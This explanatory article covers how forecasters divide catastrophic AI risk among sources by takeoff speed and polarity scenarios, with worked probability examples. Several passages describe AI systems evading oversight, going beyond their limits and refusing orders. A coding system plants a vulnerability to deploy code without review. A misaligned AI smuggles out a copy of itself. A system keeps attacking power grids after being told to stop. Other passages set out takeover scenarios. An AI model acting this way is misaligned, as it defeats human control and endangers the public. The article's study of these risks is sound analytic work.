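# How takeoff scenarios enter quantitative estimates of AI risk by source

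## Risk sources, takeoff speed and polarity

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk give the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths, a breakdown of the global order or human extinction. Many forecasters give only a single number, but others divide it among risk sources, the possible kinds of cause, because a government needs different policies to guard against terrorists with AI tools than against the AI systems themselves. Some of these forecasters use scenarios to divide the number. They judge how likely AI is to develop along different paths, and then how likely each source is to cause a catastrophe on each path.

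Two people can agree on how dangerous each source of risk is at each takeoff speed and still rank the sources differently. Suppose Ruth and Tom both think that in a fast takeoff, where AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, there is a 30% chance that AI systems with unintended goals cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance that people who misuse AI cause one. For a slow takeoff, they both put these chances at 4% and 8%. But Ruth gives a fast takeoff a probability of 50%, and Tom gives it 10%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, Ruth expects 500 fast takeoffs, with 150 catastrophes from unintended goals and 25 from misuse, and 500 slow ones, with 20 and 40. Her totals are 170 and 65, so she ranks unintended goals first. Tom's totals are 66 and 77, so he ranks misuse first.

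The numbers are invented, but people do disagree on this point. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the chains of reasoning behind speakers' conclusions about AI risk, and several of them depend on speed. Some speakers hold that physical and infrastructural limits rule out a fast takeover, and infer that society will have time to observe, debate and respond.

### The sources of risk

Misalignment means that AI systems pursue goals that their developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical coding system whose developers reward it based on how many of its code changes go live. The system acquires the goal of getting changes deployed. As long as humans review everything closely, this looks much like the goal of writing good code. Once the developers give it more permissions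 and less oversight, it plants a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without any review.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause great harm or seize power, as when a hacker uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Sources define misuse differently. Shah and colleagues count only harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so their definition excludes a company that takes over a country with its own model. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) include states and corporations among those who can misuse AI, but they class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, their term for a structural risk.

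An accident is harm that nobody intended and the AI system did not knowingly cause. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, call such cases mistakes. They classify harm as misalignment when the reason for it lies in the system or its training, such as a bad reward or a bad goal, and as a mistake when the reason is that the system never received certain facts about the outside world.

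Many estimates count accidents under another source of risk instead of listing them separately. Shah and colleagues set them aside because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as an amplifier of every other risk. Older writing instead classed misalignment as a type of accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a prevailing split into misuse and accident, where "accident" covered any AI system that behaved in unintended ways. Negligent but unintended events fall somewhere between these two categories, and a commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads its author as saying that such events could make up most of the probability of an existential catastrophe.

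Structural risk is harm from competition, incentives or shifts of power that no single actor intends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. AI could help one state track another's previously secure missiles and submarines. The other state, fearing the loss of its forces, would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI systems, and every machine might have worked as designed. To test whether a risk is structural, they suggest imagining that one person had behaved differently. If the level of risk stays about the same, the cause is structural.

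By that test, many apparent accidents also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

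Some estimates use the category of loss of control, a catastrophe in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems, while others use misalignment. The two categories only partly overlap. Shah and colleagues place active loss of control under misalignment, but a gradual handover of political and economic responsibilities to AI under structural risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed the published overviews and found their categories "fairly subjective". Some overviews have three categories and others four, with boundaries in different places. A risk source can therefore look larger in one estimate than in another simply because the estimate's author counted borderline cases under it.

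### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters have no common cut-off between fast and slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people across virtually all domains. He calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, though even a four-year doubling would be extraordinarily quick by historical standards.

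The definitions give different results if AI systems improve rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them. Bostrom's measure would then show a fast takeoff while the economic figures had barely changed. Interpreting a probability of "fast takeoff" also requires knowing the cut-off, which can vary even between works by the same author. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom first published in 2016, treats superintelligence within two years of human-level AI as a fast takeoff, though two years is "moderate" on Bostrom's own scale.

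People also disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is, whatever the cut-off. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, who think that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. AI researchers, unlike human ones, can be copied by the million, and each generation would help build a better one. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the researchers concede that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent such an explosion.

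*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues against expecting a fast takeoff through new physical technology, whether the remaining problems are easy or hard. If they are easy, even an agent that tries things at random soon finds what works, and in the paper's model superintelligence speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.8. Intelligence gives a large advantage only where there are many possible answers and the evidence is noisy, but researchers must then run many experiments, which take time. The argument seems strong for factories and laboratories, but it is weaker against a takeoff that happens mostly in software.

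A simple division into fast and slow takeoff also handles a middle case poorly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no runaway feedback, would still deliver a decade of human-only progress every year and bring many of the same dangers. A forecaster could reasonably classify that scenario as either fast or slow.

### Polarity and the four combinations

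Polarity describes whether one actor or system holds decisive AI power (a unipolar outcome) or several do (a multipolar one). The usual standard for "decisive" is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* explains as a position that no other power or group of powers on Earth could successfully oppose. Chin instead uses "polarity" to describe whether a harm comes from a single AI agent or from the interaction of many.

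Speed and polarity are separate variables, and writers on AI have described futures for all four combinations.

A fast, unipolar takeoff is the classic scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world that otherwise looks much like today's and gains control before anyone can build a rival.

A takeoff can be fast and multipolar. In a scenario that the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the flash economy, a breakthrough makes several systems superintelligent over a few months, which is slow enough for the new capabilities to spread among them. The systems agree to divide up the Earth to avoid conflict, and each runs a large part of some industry. Production increases enormously, and people are delighted. By the second year, people depend completely on the machine economy, which gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they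 need to live.

Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes a slow, multipolar scenario. Companies and governments hand more and more work to many AI systems, which pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as less reported crime instead of less crime. The systems grow more capable and influential each year. Humans lose control gradually, at no particular moment, and may not die out.

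The slow, unipolar case is perhaps the least intuitive. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AI spreading through the economy without any sudden jump, until one system buys more hardware than its competitors and uses it to improve itself. It pulls further ahead with each round of improvement and can eventually defeat all opposition.

Misaligned systems cause the catastrophe in all four stories, but people could take their place. The fast, unipolar takeover would be misuse if a government carried it out with an obedient superintelligence.

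Takeoff speed and polarity are separate variables, but a faster takeoff tends to favour a single winner. If one year of AI progress equalled a century of today's, a project one year ahead of its rivals would have a century's advantage. It is hard to say how strong this effect is, because if imitation, theft and the exchange of ideas all sped up by the same factor, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is now. According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors warn that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state.

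Forecasters think takeoff speed and polarity matter because speed affects how much time people have to correct errors, and polarity affects how many actors hold dangerous systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says a rapid transition would by default leave no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

### Conditional probability and risk shares

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose that it rains on 30 of 100 working days, and that the bus is late on 15 of the rainy days and on 7 of the 70 dry ones. The probability of a late bus given rain is then

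P(late | rain) = P(late and rain) / P(rain) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 50%.

If we know nothing about the day, the probability that the bus is late is 22%. The reverse conditional probability, that it is raining given that the bus is late, is 15 out of 22, or about 68%.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists and to estimate how likely superintelligence would be within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median answers were 10% and 75%. These estimates are conditional, so a respondent could answer 75% and still doubt that human-level machines would ever arrive.

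In AI risk estimates the scenario plays the part of the weather. The probability that a forecaster gives to a scenario, before knowing whether a catastrophe occurs, is its scenario weight. Three other quantities then need to be kept apart, since all of them come as percentages and people refer to all of them loosely as "the risk from misalignment". Conditional risk is the probability that a source causes a catastrophe, assuming a given scenario. Absolute risk is the probability that the source causes a catastrophe at all, with every scenario taken into account at its weight. Risk share is the fraction of the total catastrophe probability that comes from the source. For Ruth and Tom, with misalignment and misuse as the only sources, the figures are:

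| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario weight of a fast takeoff | 50% | 10% |
| Conditional risk from misalignment in a fast takeoff | 30% | 30% |
| Absolute risk from misalignment | 17% | 6.6% |
| Absolute risk from all sources | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Risk share of misalignment | 72% | 46% |

If each of them told a newspaper only the conditional risk, readers would think they agreed. The share can also mislead, because it doesn't show how large the total risk is. A third forecaster who kept Ruth's scenario weights but thought every danger ten times smaller would put the absolute risk from misalignment at 1.7% and still report a share of 72%. A source's share can also change even if the risk from that source doesn't. If better defences against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks halved Ruth's figures for misuse, the share from misalignment would rise from 72% to 84%.

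The shares add up to 100% only if each catastrophe has one source, and real catastrophes may have more than one. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which they classify as a combination of misalignment and misuse. A forecaster has to assign such a catastrophe to one source, split it between the two, or put mixed cases in a separate category. Counting it in full under both would push the total above 100%.

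## Choosing the scenarios and giving them probabilities

Scenario weights add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario in the set comes true. If two scenarios overlap, adding their weights counts some futures twice. A forecaster who gives 40% to "a race between the United States and China" and 30% to "a fast takeoff" cannot add the two figures, because a race could end in a fast takeoff. A set can also leave out some futures. For example, neither fast nor slow takeoff includes a world in which AI never reaches human level. The forecaster can add a third scenario for that world, or state that every weight assumes human-level AI will arrive.

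People should also be able to check afterwards which scenario came true. A historian with complete economic records could apply Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which depends only on how quickly output doubled. Other definitions are harder to apply. According to Sarma and colleagues, scenario writers typically call a takeoff fast when capabilities jump in ways that "outpace external observation", so two historians could disagree about a case where a laboratory's staff had followed every step but nobody outside had noticed.

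Forecasters need to specify when they are judging polarity, as well as how they define it. In Kokotajlo's slow, unipolar story, one system pulls ahead only late on, so a forecaster would call that world multipolar when AI reaches human level but unipolar at the end.

### Where to draw the line between fast and slow

People who use different cut-offs can seem to disagree when they don't, even if each cut-off is clear. In the earlier example, Ruth gave a fast takeoff a probability of 50% and Tom gave it 10%. Suppose they hold the same beliefs about speed, shown in the second column below, but Ruth calls any takeoff under three years fast, while Tom calls only those under one year fast.

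| Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Probability | Ruth's conditional risk from misalignment | Contribution to her absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 to 3 years | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Over 3 years | 50% | 4% | 2% |

If Ruth adopted Tom's cut-off, her weight for a fast takeoff would fall from 50% to 10% without any change of mind.

Ruth's conditional risks would have to change too. The 30% she originally gave for misalignment in a fast takeoff is an average over all takeoffs shorter than three years. With the line at one year, she would give 50% for a fast takeoff and about 13% for a slow one, and her absolute risk would still be 17%. Combining a weight from one estimate with a conditional risk from another that uses a different cut-off produces errors. For example, the 10% weight combined with Ruth's original risks of 30% and 4% gives an absolute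 risk of 6.6%, well under half of her own estimate.

Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, shows the same effect in real answers, since the median probability of superintelligence rose steeply when the cut-off moved from two years to thirty. For two years, the mean was 19% and the median 10%, so a forecaster who used the mean would give a fast takeoff nearly double the weight. The weight also depends on which experts the forecaster relies on, since the two-year medians were 10% and 15% in the two more theoretical groups of respondents and 5% in both of the more technical ones.

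### Ways of building the set

One way to build a set of scenarios is to collect existing stories about AI takeover and find the variables that distinguish them. Three variables are enough to distinguish seven of the best-known stories: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems pursue. The third variable includes how the goals went wrong. Developers may have trained a system on the wrong objective, or the system may have learned a different one during training.

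Speed and polarity work well as scenario variables, but goals don't, at least for comparing risk sources. A scenario that specifies misaligned AI already assumes part of what the forecaster wants to estimate. The seven takeover stories also all end in a takeover, so probabilities that divide the takeovers among them are posterior scenario weights. To get ordinary scenario weights, the forecaster also has to count the futures that start the same way but end without a takeover.

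Another approach is to choose the variables first and write the stories afterwards. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. In the web edition, *The future of AI*, "fast" means that automated AI research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, while "gradual" means that progress levels off and leaves narrower systems. A centralised world has one dominant developer, and a decentralised one has several competitors.

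Each of the five scenarios has two endings. In the Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, a last enormous training run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and people settle into using cheap, useful AI tools. In the other, the training run succeeds and a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments with ransomware.

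The paired endings suit a risk estimate because each scenario sets the conditions and leaves open whether disaster follows. But the study introduces its scenarios without giving them probabilities, and adding them would be hard. The authors chose the five scenarios partly to provoke thought, and they call their axes "not precisely defined". In Big AI, for example, a handful of companies are in control, which falls between a single dominant developer and open competition. Plateau's second ending includes a jump in capabilities, so it is unclear whether that future belongs under gradual progress.

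Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues describe a disagreement about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and others that follows AI from current systems through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Its supporters think the detail forces critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a story can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. A scenario for a risk estimate therefore has to be a broad category that many different stories would fit.

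The most ambitious approach is to list every variable that might matter. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at around four to six variables. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14. These include takeoff speed, the region that leads in AI, and how well companies coordinate on safety. Each variable has three or four possible values, 47 in total, and choosing one value for each gives 15,116,544 possible futures. (The multiplication that produces this number actually uses 46 values, so the paper seems to have miscounted somewhere.)

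To reduce this to a manageable set, Kilian and his co-authors used general morphological analysis. They asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate the likelihood and impact of each value. They then paired every value with every other, averaged the ratings for each pair, and removed contradictory pairs. Clustering the rest produced four scenarios, which they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". The experts were confident that the future would contain many AI agents, less certain about a scenario with one powerful agent, and concerned about alignment failures and AI systems that seek influence.

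This method is good at finding combinations that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't produce probabilities for the scenarios. If experts give a fast takeoff a likelihood of 20% and international cooperation 60%, the average is 40%, but the probability of both is at most 20%. The main source of risk is also one of the 14 variables, so a scenario may include misuse or misalignment from the start. Convergence Analysis adds that the four scenarios are only as predictive as the expert forecasts behind them.

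A small set of scenarios is usually more practical for a numerical estimate. Two speeds and two polarities make four scenarios, so with four risk sources the forecaster has to supply 16 conditional risks. Adding another yes-or-no variable, such as whether governments have the political will to intervene, doubles that to 32.

### Evidence on takeoff speed

A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff usually relies on the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their simplest calibrated model it happens when

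return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

Each term measures how much one quantity grows when another does. The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given ability) with growth in research inputs. The authors estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. For the third term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and get about 6.5. Nobody has measured the middle term well. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

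The authors then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on that model's abilities and risks, the company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

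Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, a twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so total research effort rises by less than people's productivity does.

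But the current figure may be higher than 9%, which is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. The authors assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth when improvements to the whole training process count. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which is below the 9% average. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth gives a threshold of about 18%. The calculation supports the authors' tentative view that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it doesn't rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

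Direct tests of AI research ability are also mixed. According to the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 system cards, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Besides the hardware limits and diminishing returns that Hinton and his co-authors mention, local opposition could slow AI progress. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

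A self-sustaining acceleration would not guarantee a fast takeoff. It might stop when AI had improved everything it was good at improving and another part of the process became the bottleneck. Or AI might get rapidly better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and only slowly better at everything else. A forecaster could account for these possibilities by splitting the estimate into steps. Suppose they give a 40% chance that the loop becomes self-sustaining once AI reaches human level, and a 50% chance that, if it does, it leads to superintelligence within a year. The probability of a fast takeoff is then 20%, plus the chance of reaching one by another route, such as a sudden increase in computing power.

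Published forecasts don't provide this weight directly. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark's number is much higher partly because he was forecasting a different event. Even if an AI system could build its successor unaided, AI might still take years to get far beyond human ability.

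Past forecasts of this kind also give little reason for confidence. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts debated for months and still couldn't agree about AI. It therefore seems sensible to use a range of weights for takeoff speed instead of a single number.

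### Evidence on polarity

Polarity depends on whether a leading developer or country can keep its lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two economies, a leader and a follower, to find out when a temporary lead in AI turns into lasting economic dominance. The central equation describes how the difference in the quality of their AI changes over time:

change in quality gap = temporary head start + λ × quality gap + β × deployment gap.

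The number λ (lambda) measures how the gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. At −0.14, for example, half the gap disappears in about five years. If λ is positive, the leader uses its better AI to build even better AI, and the gap widens. The number β (beta) measures how much a country's AI improves through wider use.

A leader can pull away even when λ is negative. Wider use may improve its AI, which may in turn encourage wider use, and this cycle may run faster than knowledge leaks to the follower. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford. Dominance therefore doesn't require self-improving AI, at least in the model.

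Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and random values for most of the other quantities. The follower eventually caught up in 20% to 24% of runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made dominance more extreme. When capital adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

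These percentages depend on how often the simulations included self-improving AI, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λ from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about five out of eight runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ, meaning that AI was self-improving. The leader therefore reached that gap in roughly 78% of runs with self-improving AI and only about 5% of the others. A forecaster who accepted those two rates but gave self-improving AI a 20% chance would put the probability of such a gap at about 20%, instead of the 51% across all runs.

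The follower's chances of recovery also depend on whether AI is improving itself. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including strict controls on advanced chips, that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. In runs that would otherwise have reached the hundredfold gap, the strongest version of the package prevented that gap within 20 years 93% of the time without self-improving AI, but only 12% of the time with it.

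The model is more useful for comparing these cases than for estimating their probabilities. It leaves out misuse, misalignment and loss of control, any of which could end the competition early. A country with 100 times its rival's income would not necessarily control the world, particularly if the rival had nuclear weapons. Sytsma chose the head starts himself, so a forecaster needs other evidence about how far apart the leading developers are.

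### Why polarity depends on speed

If the leading AI developer has a fixed lead over its nearest rival, it reaches superintelligence before the rival reaches human-level AI only if takeoff is shorter than the lead. Suppose the lead is six months. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader has superintelligence three months before its rival has human-level AI. If takeoff lasts five years and progress is steady, the rival is nine-tenths of the way from human-level AI to superintelligence when the leader gets there, and it has had years to form alliances and build defences.

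Real leads may not stay fixed. Theft or the publication of research could shorten them, and a leader that invests its extra income could lengthen its lead during a slow takeoff, as in Sytsma's model. Cunningham and colleagues and Hinton's group warn that rapid acceleration could also widen a small lead. That would strengthen the link between a fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome.

A forecaster should therefore estimate polarity separately for each speed. Suppose they give a fast takeoff 20%, and put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 70% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is slow. The four scenario weights are then:

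| | Unipolar | Multipolar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Slow takeoff | 12% | 68% | 80% |
| Total | 26% | 74% | 100% |

If the forecaster instead treated speed and polarity as independent, they would multiply 20% by 26% and give a fast, unipolar takeoff only 5.2%. They would give a slow, unipolar takeoff about 21% instead of 12%. The totals for each speed and each polarity would still be correct, so checking only those totals would not reveal the mistake.

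## Estimating the risk from each source within a scenario

Once the scenarios have weights, the forecaster estimates the risk from each source within each scenario. For misalignment in a fast, unipolar takeoff, for example, they suppose that one developer's AI goes from human level to superintelligence within a year, before any rival's AI reaches human level. They then estimate the probability that misaligned AI kills, say, more than 10% of the world's population by 2100.

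The threshold for a catastrophe has to stay the same throughout. If misalignment counts only when it causes extinction, but misuse counts from a million deaths upwards, the lower threshold alone will make misuse look larger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that can overlap: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real influence over the long-term future. Including disempowerment would probably raise the estimate for misalignment more than the estimate for engineered pandemics.

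### Supposing a fast takeoff and causing one

A fast takeoff is also evidence about other conditions. Takeoff may have been fast because developers were racing each other, and developers in a race probably spend less time on safety. The conditional risk estimate should reflect this, even though the scenario is defined only by speed.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 possible futures, with a race between developers in half of them. The numbers are invented.

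| | Race | No race | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoffs | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Misalignment catastrophes in fast takeoffs | 120 (40%) | 10 (10%) | 130 (32.5%) |
| Slow takeoffs | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Misalignment catastrophes in slow takeoffs | 40 (20%) | 20 (5%) | 60 (10%) |

The conditional risk from misalignment is 32.5% for a fast takeoff and 10% for a slow one. If a government could make every takeoff slow without affecting whether developers race, the 500 futures with a race would each have a 20% risk and the other 500 a 5% risk. That gives 125 catastrophes, or 12.5%, whereas a government relying on the 10% conditional risk would have expected only 100. Making every takeoff fast would produce a risk of 25% rather than 32.5%, because only half of those futures would involve a race, compared with three-quarters of the takeoffs that are fast without intervention.

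A forecaster who wants the absolute risk needs the conditional figures. Weighting them by the probability of each scenario gives 40% × 32.5% + 60% × 10% = 19%, which matches the 190 catastrophes in the table. Using 25% and 12.5% would give 17.5%, which is too low. A policymaker deciding whether to slow AI down needs the effect of the intervention, which depends on how AI is slowed. If a treaty between rivals slowed takeoff and also ended the race, the risk in this example would fall to 5%.

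Forecasters treat conditions as evidence. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people how various events would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One event was that by 2070 no AI system would be both generally capable and well aligned. The six experts who answered raised their estimates by an average factor of 1.5, while eight superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8 on average. The study suggests that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned general AI as a sign that there would be no general AI at all.

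The study did not limit participants to causal links. Similarly, *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, suggests pairing events when one might cause the other or when a third factor might cause both. A policymaker therefore can't assume that such forecasts show what would happen if a government brought about the condition.

### Scenarios that contain the answer

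Some scenarios are partly defined by their outcomes. If a forecaster divides fast takeoffs into "controlled" and "uncontrolled", the risk of losing control is zero in the first group by definition, and close to 100% in the second. These conditional risks are uninformative because the forecaster has already estimated the risk of losing control when choosing the scenario weights. A 70% weight for a controlled takeoff is an estimate of how likely humans are to stay in control. It would be better to define the scenarios by a condition that people could check before knowing the outcome, such as how many months the leading developer spent testing its system.

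A condition can also be a step toward catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters to suppose that by 2050 AI systems had unintentionally killed more than a million people, and that experts thought the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. On average, the superforecasters multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 23, although one strong opinion greatly affected this result. The condition is a good example of the informative warning signs the researchers were looking for, but it would make a poor scenario for comparing sources of risk, because it assumes that more than a million people have already died and rules out deliberate misuse as the cause.

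### Catastrophes with more than one source

Suppose criminals steal an AI system, remove its safeguards and use it to attack power grids. The system then copies itself across the internet and continues the attack after the criminals order it to stop. The resulting catastrophe would not have happened without both the criminals and the system's unintended goals.

The forecaster's rule for classifying catastrophes that involve both misalignment and misuse can determine which source ranks first. For example, in one scenario, misalignment alone might have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, misuse alone a 5% chance, and the two together a 3% chance.

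| Rule for mixed cases | Misalignment | Misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the source that started the catastrophe | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Count the source that made it unstoppable | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Split each case equally | 7.5% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Count every source that was necessary | 9% | 8% | 17% |

McCaslin and colleagues used a version of the last rule to decide whether AI had caused an extinction. They counted events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. This test works for a yes-or-no question about AI, but it can't divide the risk among sources when a catastrophe would not have happened without two of them.

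Attributing a catastrophe to the source that started it is simple, but some catastrophes have no clear start, such as the gradual loss of control in Christiano's story. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts possible AI disasters into overlapping families, including a "hot mess" category for bad outcomes with many contributing factors and no single cause. Its author guesses that if AI turns out badly, the outcome will be of this kind. If so, the rule for mixed cases could affect each source's share of the risk more than any of the conditional risks do. The safest approach is to report mixed cases separately, so that readers can apply a different rule.

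### Catastrophes that rule out others

After an AI takeover, no human would be in a position to seize power. Statisticians call such events competing risks, because whichever happens first can prevent the other. Medical researchers deal with competing risks when a patient who might have died of cancer dies of a heart attack first.

Suppose that in a fast, unipolar takeoff there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 20% chance that a small group of people uses AI to seize power. The probability of a human seizure of power is then 70% × 20% = 14%, and the total risk from the two sources is 44%. Adding 30% and 20% would give 50%, which is too high because the 20% applies only if there is no AI takeover.

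If better safety research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 15%, the probability of a human seizure of power rises from 14% to 17%, even though nobody has become more ambitious or better equipped. Its share of the total risk rises from 32% to 53%, so it becomes the larger risk.

The 20% is also hard to estimate because the absence of an AI takeover suggests that AI systems do what their controllers want, which would help anyone planning a coup. The forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of a seizure of power specifically for futures in which AI stayed obedient.

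The order isn't fixed, however. A government could use early AI systems to seize power before any AI could take over by itself. Some catastrophes also don't prevent others. People could survive an engineered pandemic and then lose control of AI ten years later. One solution is to count only the first catastrophe in each future, which keeps the total below 100% but gives more weight to sources that can cause harm early.

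### What studies of conditional forecasts have found

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts who were worried about AI then answered questions from a shorter list, estimating the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Before considering any of the events, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%.

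One question was about something close to polarity. Participants considered a world where, by 2030, either the United States and China were both spending heavily on AI, with little collaboration and similar economic strength, or private investment was very high and no company was dominant. This barely changed the average estimate of extinction risk from AI, which was multiplied by 1.0 for the superforecasters and 1.1 for the four experts who answered. Polarity could still affect the ranking of risk sources, because the estimates covered all AI sources together. If competition made misuse more likely and an AI takeover less likely, the two effects could cancel out in the total.

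Participants often struggled to give consistent answers. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, gives an event a 20% chance, and says that the risk would be 10% if the event happened. The event alone would then contribute 20% × 10% = 2%, more than the 1% total. The researchers' survey software checked for this mistake and prompted people to revise their answers.

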